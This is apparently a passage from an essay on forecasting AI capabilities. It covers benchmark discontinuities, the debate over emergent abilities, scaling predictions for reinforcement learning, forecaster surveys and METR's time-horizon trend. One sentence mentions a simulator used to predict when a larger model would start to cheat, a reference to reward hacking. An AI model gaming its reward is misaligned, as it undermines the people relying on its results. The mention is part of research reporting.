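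On average, a trend had 0.001 large, clear discontinuities per year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it went looking for jumps. Two of its cases concerned AI, chess and AlexNet, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet is the neural network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

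These rates are less informative about AI than they look, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, and scores on AI benchmarks improve quickly. If a score has been doubling every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a result about 1,000 times higher than the trend. Few benchmarks allow a score that high. A field could therefore have no discontinuities by this measure and still change very abruptly for anyone who has to respond to it.

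The historical cases are more useful for understanding why jumps happen. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, put the record speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count toward this record until one could fly the whole distance. Someone tracking the range of aeroplanes as well as the crossing record could have predicted the jump. Montezuma's Revenge has a similar threshold, since an agent scores nothing until it reaches the first key.

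### Sudden abilities in language models

A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that came next in a text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, the amount of text and the computing power. Particular abilities can still appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version managed 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version managed 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

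*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. Such an ability is hard to forecast from small models because their scores are all at chance level and show no trend to extrapolate.

It also gives little idea of what the obstacle is. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its creators suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much training computation and no major change of design. Similarly, most agents did poorly at the Atari game Solaris for years, and the only change needed was a longer training sequence.

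### Ten steps that must all succeed

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that researchers had mostly created the jumps by their choice of metric. (This is Rylan Schaeffer, not the Schaeffer who wrote about Go programs.) Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model has a probability p of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, then

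chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

For an answer that takes ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step problem, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% per step adds only 1.5 correct steps on average, but it raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. Test size also matters. At 50% per step, a model solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems and seem to have no ability.

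Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict metric but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also made image-recognition networks, in which no one had reported sudden jumps, appear to jump by scoring them more harshly.

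This explains many of the graphs well, but it doesn't establish that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, claimed in its article on the paper. A curve that is smooth in hindsight helps a forecaster only if someone was measuring the right thing beforehand, and even a small error in predicting it can matter a lot. In the ten-step example, a forecaster who predicts 90% accuracy per step when the truth is 95% will expect 35% of answers to be correct instead of 60%. The jump is also real for users, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to them.

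Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models stay near chance on two exam-style benchmarks until their loss falls below a certain level. This held under the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in another family of models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network with too few layers cannot solve at all. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't show that they are common.

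*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also notes that training runs that differ only in their random starting point sometimes split into two groups, one with a given ability and one without it. The average over many such runs can rise gradually even though each run jumps. The single high-scoring run in Montezuma's Revenge in 2016 looks similar.

### When the metric is also the reward

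Switching from the worst Atari game to the median can turn an abrupt graph into a smooth one, because the median mostly reflects the other games. It doesn't uncover hidden progress in the worst game, so this is not the same issue, even though in both cases the shape of the graph depends on how the results are summarized.

Counting rooms would be the closer equivalent of counting correct digits. Never Give Up crossed 14 rooms of Pitfall! before it reached its first treasure, so a graph of rooms visited would have started to rise before the score did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for measurements like this, which change before the visible jump, whenever someone claims that an ability appeared suddenly.

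Language models also learn differently from DQN. A model trained on text learns something from every token, so it can improve at each step of an answer long before it gets the whole answer right. DQN learned only from points, so if it never reached a reward, its score of zero was a fair description of what it had learned. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore fits learning from text much better than it fits reinforcement learning with rare rewards.

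This distinction now matters for language models too, because companies also train them with reinforcement learning, often on problems where only the final answer earns a reward. These models start with a much better chance of success than an Atari agent. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, while ten random joystick actions will match a particular sequence about once in 3.6 trillion. The model's first few successes should therefore come quickly, and its later improvement may look sudden. On problems where the model almost never succeeds, the score can stay flat for the same reason it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

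### Predicting reinforcement learning from small runs

Several groups have tried to predict the results of large reinforcement learning training runs from small ones, as researchers have done for language models using smooth loss curves.

In 2021 Andy Jones trained agents to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He used the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns only by playing against itself. Performance depended so regularly on computing power and board size that he could predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones. In the range where more training still helped, an agent needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of their games. This supports Brundage's reasoning before the Lee Sedol match, when he extrapolated AlphaGo's rating to more hardware. But self-play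 avoids the problem of rare rewards, because every game ends with a winner.

In a 2023 study of single-agent games, Jacob Hilton and two colleagues at OpenAI noted that an agent's average score may not rise smoothly. They instead measured its "intrinsic performance", which is the least computing power that any model in the same family needed to reach the agent's score. For example, if models in the family need at least 10 units of computing to score 50 points and at least 1,000 units to score 60, an agent that scores 60 has an intrinsic performance of 1,000, however much computing it used. Intrinsic performance followed power laws in network size and the amount of play.

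The laws are useful for deciding how large a network to train with a given budget, but much less useful for predicting a jump in points. Converting intrinsic performance back into a score requires knowing how much computing each score takes, and nobody knows this for scores that haven't been reached yet. Like counting correct digits instead of correct answers, the change of metric produces a smooth curve but moves the unpredictability into the conversion between metrics.

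In 2025 Oleh Rybkin and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of actions, as DQN does. Researchers had thought that these agents scaled unpredictably. Rybkin's group varied how often an agent learns from each new step of play, and found a regular trade-off between the amount of play and the amount of computing needed to reach a given score. From small runs they could estimate how much of each a larger run would need. Others had changed the same setting to make Rainbow learn from far less play, so a forecaster with such curves in 2017 might have expected that improvement. However, the group tested its method on simulated robots and similar control tasks, not on the Atari hold-outs.

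In 2025, a group led by researchers at Meta published reinforcement learning experiments on language models that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The group fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and extended it to as much as 100,000 GPU-hours, which predicted the results well. An S-curve includes a ceiling, which Brundage's trend lines lacked. The SimHack simulator of 2026 similarly used runs of a smaller model to predict when a larger one would start to cheat.

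All of these methods predict the results of scaling up a training recipe that stays fixed, or nearly so. They might well have predicted Ape-X's gain from playing more, but they would not have predicted Never Give Up's results from R2D2's, because the novelty bonus changed the recipe.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to outcomes that later occurred. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

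| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. But the four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four. Across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

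The same people expected far too much of green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real figure, and the experts' was 60 times. Something about AI in particular led them to expect too little, much as it had led the researchers surveyed in 2016 to expect the Atari milestone years later than it came.

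Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which are easy for such a program. The lesson is still the one Brundage drew from his own results in 2018.

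Practice seems to help some forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI researchers and superforecasters greatly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

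Forecasts of AI progress could still be far too low in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

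The apparent five-year error rests on a test set of only 15 hard problems. A commenter on the article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best single score rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems solved by any model rose only from 20% to 33%. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but a forecaster who had counted problems solved by any model would have been less surprised. On Atari, the combined results of R2D2 and Never Give Up gave the same kind of early warning.

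### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A group of forecasters who followed AI closely did better. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them recruited through its readers, to predict what scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that helped analyse the results, compared the median forecasts with the actual scores. The last column below shows the expected rise divided by the actual rise. Both rises are measured from starting scores that include o3, a strong OpenAI model whose results came out while people were still answering.

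| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

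Two forecasts were almost exact, and the others were fairly good for predictions made a year ahead. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because by the time many people answered, o3 had already raised the score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the rise to 40.7%. Some respondents also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum, and Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered the limit.

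Their Cybench forecast was wrong partly because they expected laboratories not to publish high hacking scores. As with AlphaStar, forecasting the published record meant predicting both what systems could do and which results companies would publish.

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Here too, people forecast best where someone had measured steady progress, and benchmark scores helped them little in judging the consequences of that progress.

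### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters now watch most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that completes most ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

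METR first published the trend in March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour and had been doubling every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a faster pace for the latest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's newest figure in November.

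| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, for 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks. Extending the original trend, which doubled every seven months, from one hour in March 2025 would have predicted about seven hours, too low by a factor of almost four. At the old rate, models would have reached 27 hours about 13 months later than they did, so the jump was far short of a ten-year discontinuity. A ten-year jump on that trend would mean going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years.

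Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a clear test of when to abandon a trend. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Cotra extended the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, and raised that to 24 because progress might be speeding up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

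So far her first forecast looks better. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, and at the current pace models would need almost seven more months to reach 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate that changed her mind was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the November figure comes from new tasks, which may be harder for models than older ones that take people equally long, and because she had doubted that METR could measure such long horizons.

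Her doubt points to a weakness in how the horizons are measured. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

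An extra hour of task length also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty, just as an extra handicap stone in Go may not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A steadily improving model's time horizon will therefore seem to jump within the two-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed that range by March 2025.

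### What a long horizon leaves out

Atari researchers called agents superhuman for beating a games tester, although the best players' records were many times higher. METR's trend can lead to a similar overestimate of ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

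Real work is messier than a test task with a clear goal and an automatic check, so a gap is expected, and a constant gap wouldn't matter much for forecasting growth. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. That is a more serious problem for predicting useful work from benchmark scores, though four months is a short period.

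METR has begun to test work that is harder to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. A forecaster who extends a trend from those subjects to research judgment assumes that skill will carry over to tasks with much less to learn from. The hard Atari games are a reason not to take that for granted.

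### When the systems help to build their successors

A better Atari agent did not speed up the design of the next one, so the pace of progress depended on researchers and their computers. Language models now write code and run experiments for the companies that train them, which adds a new source of error to forecasts. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much this work was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

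Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Even one year ahead, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the original doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of about 90 hours in November 2027, while the current 3.6 months gives about 270. If the pace immediately doubled again, the horizon would be about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of a person's working time.
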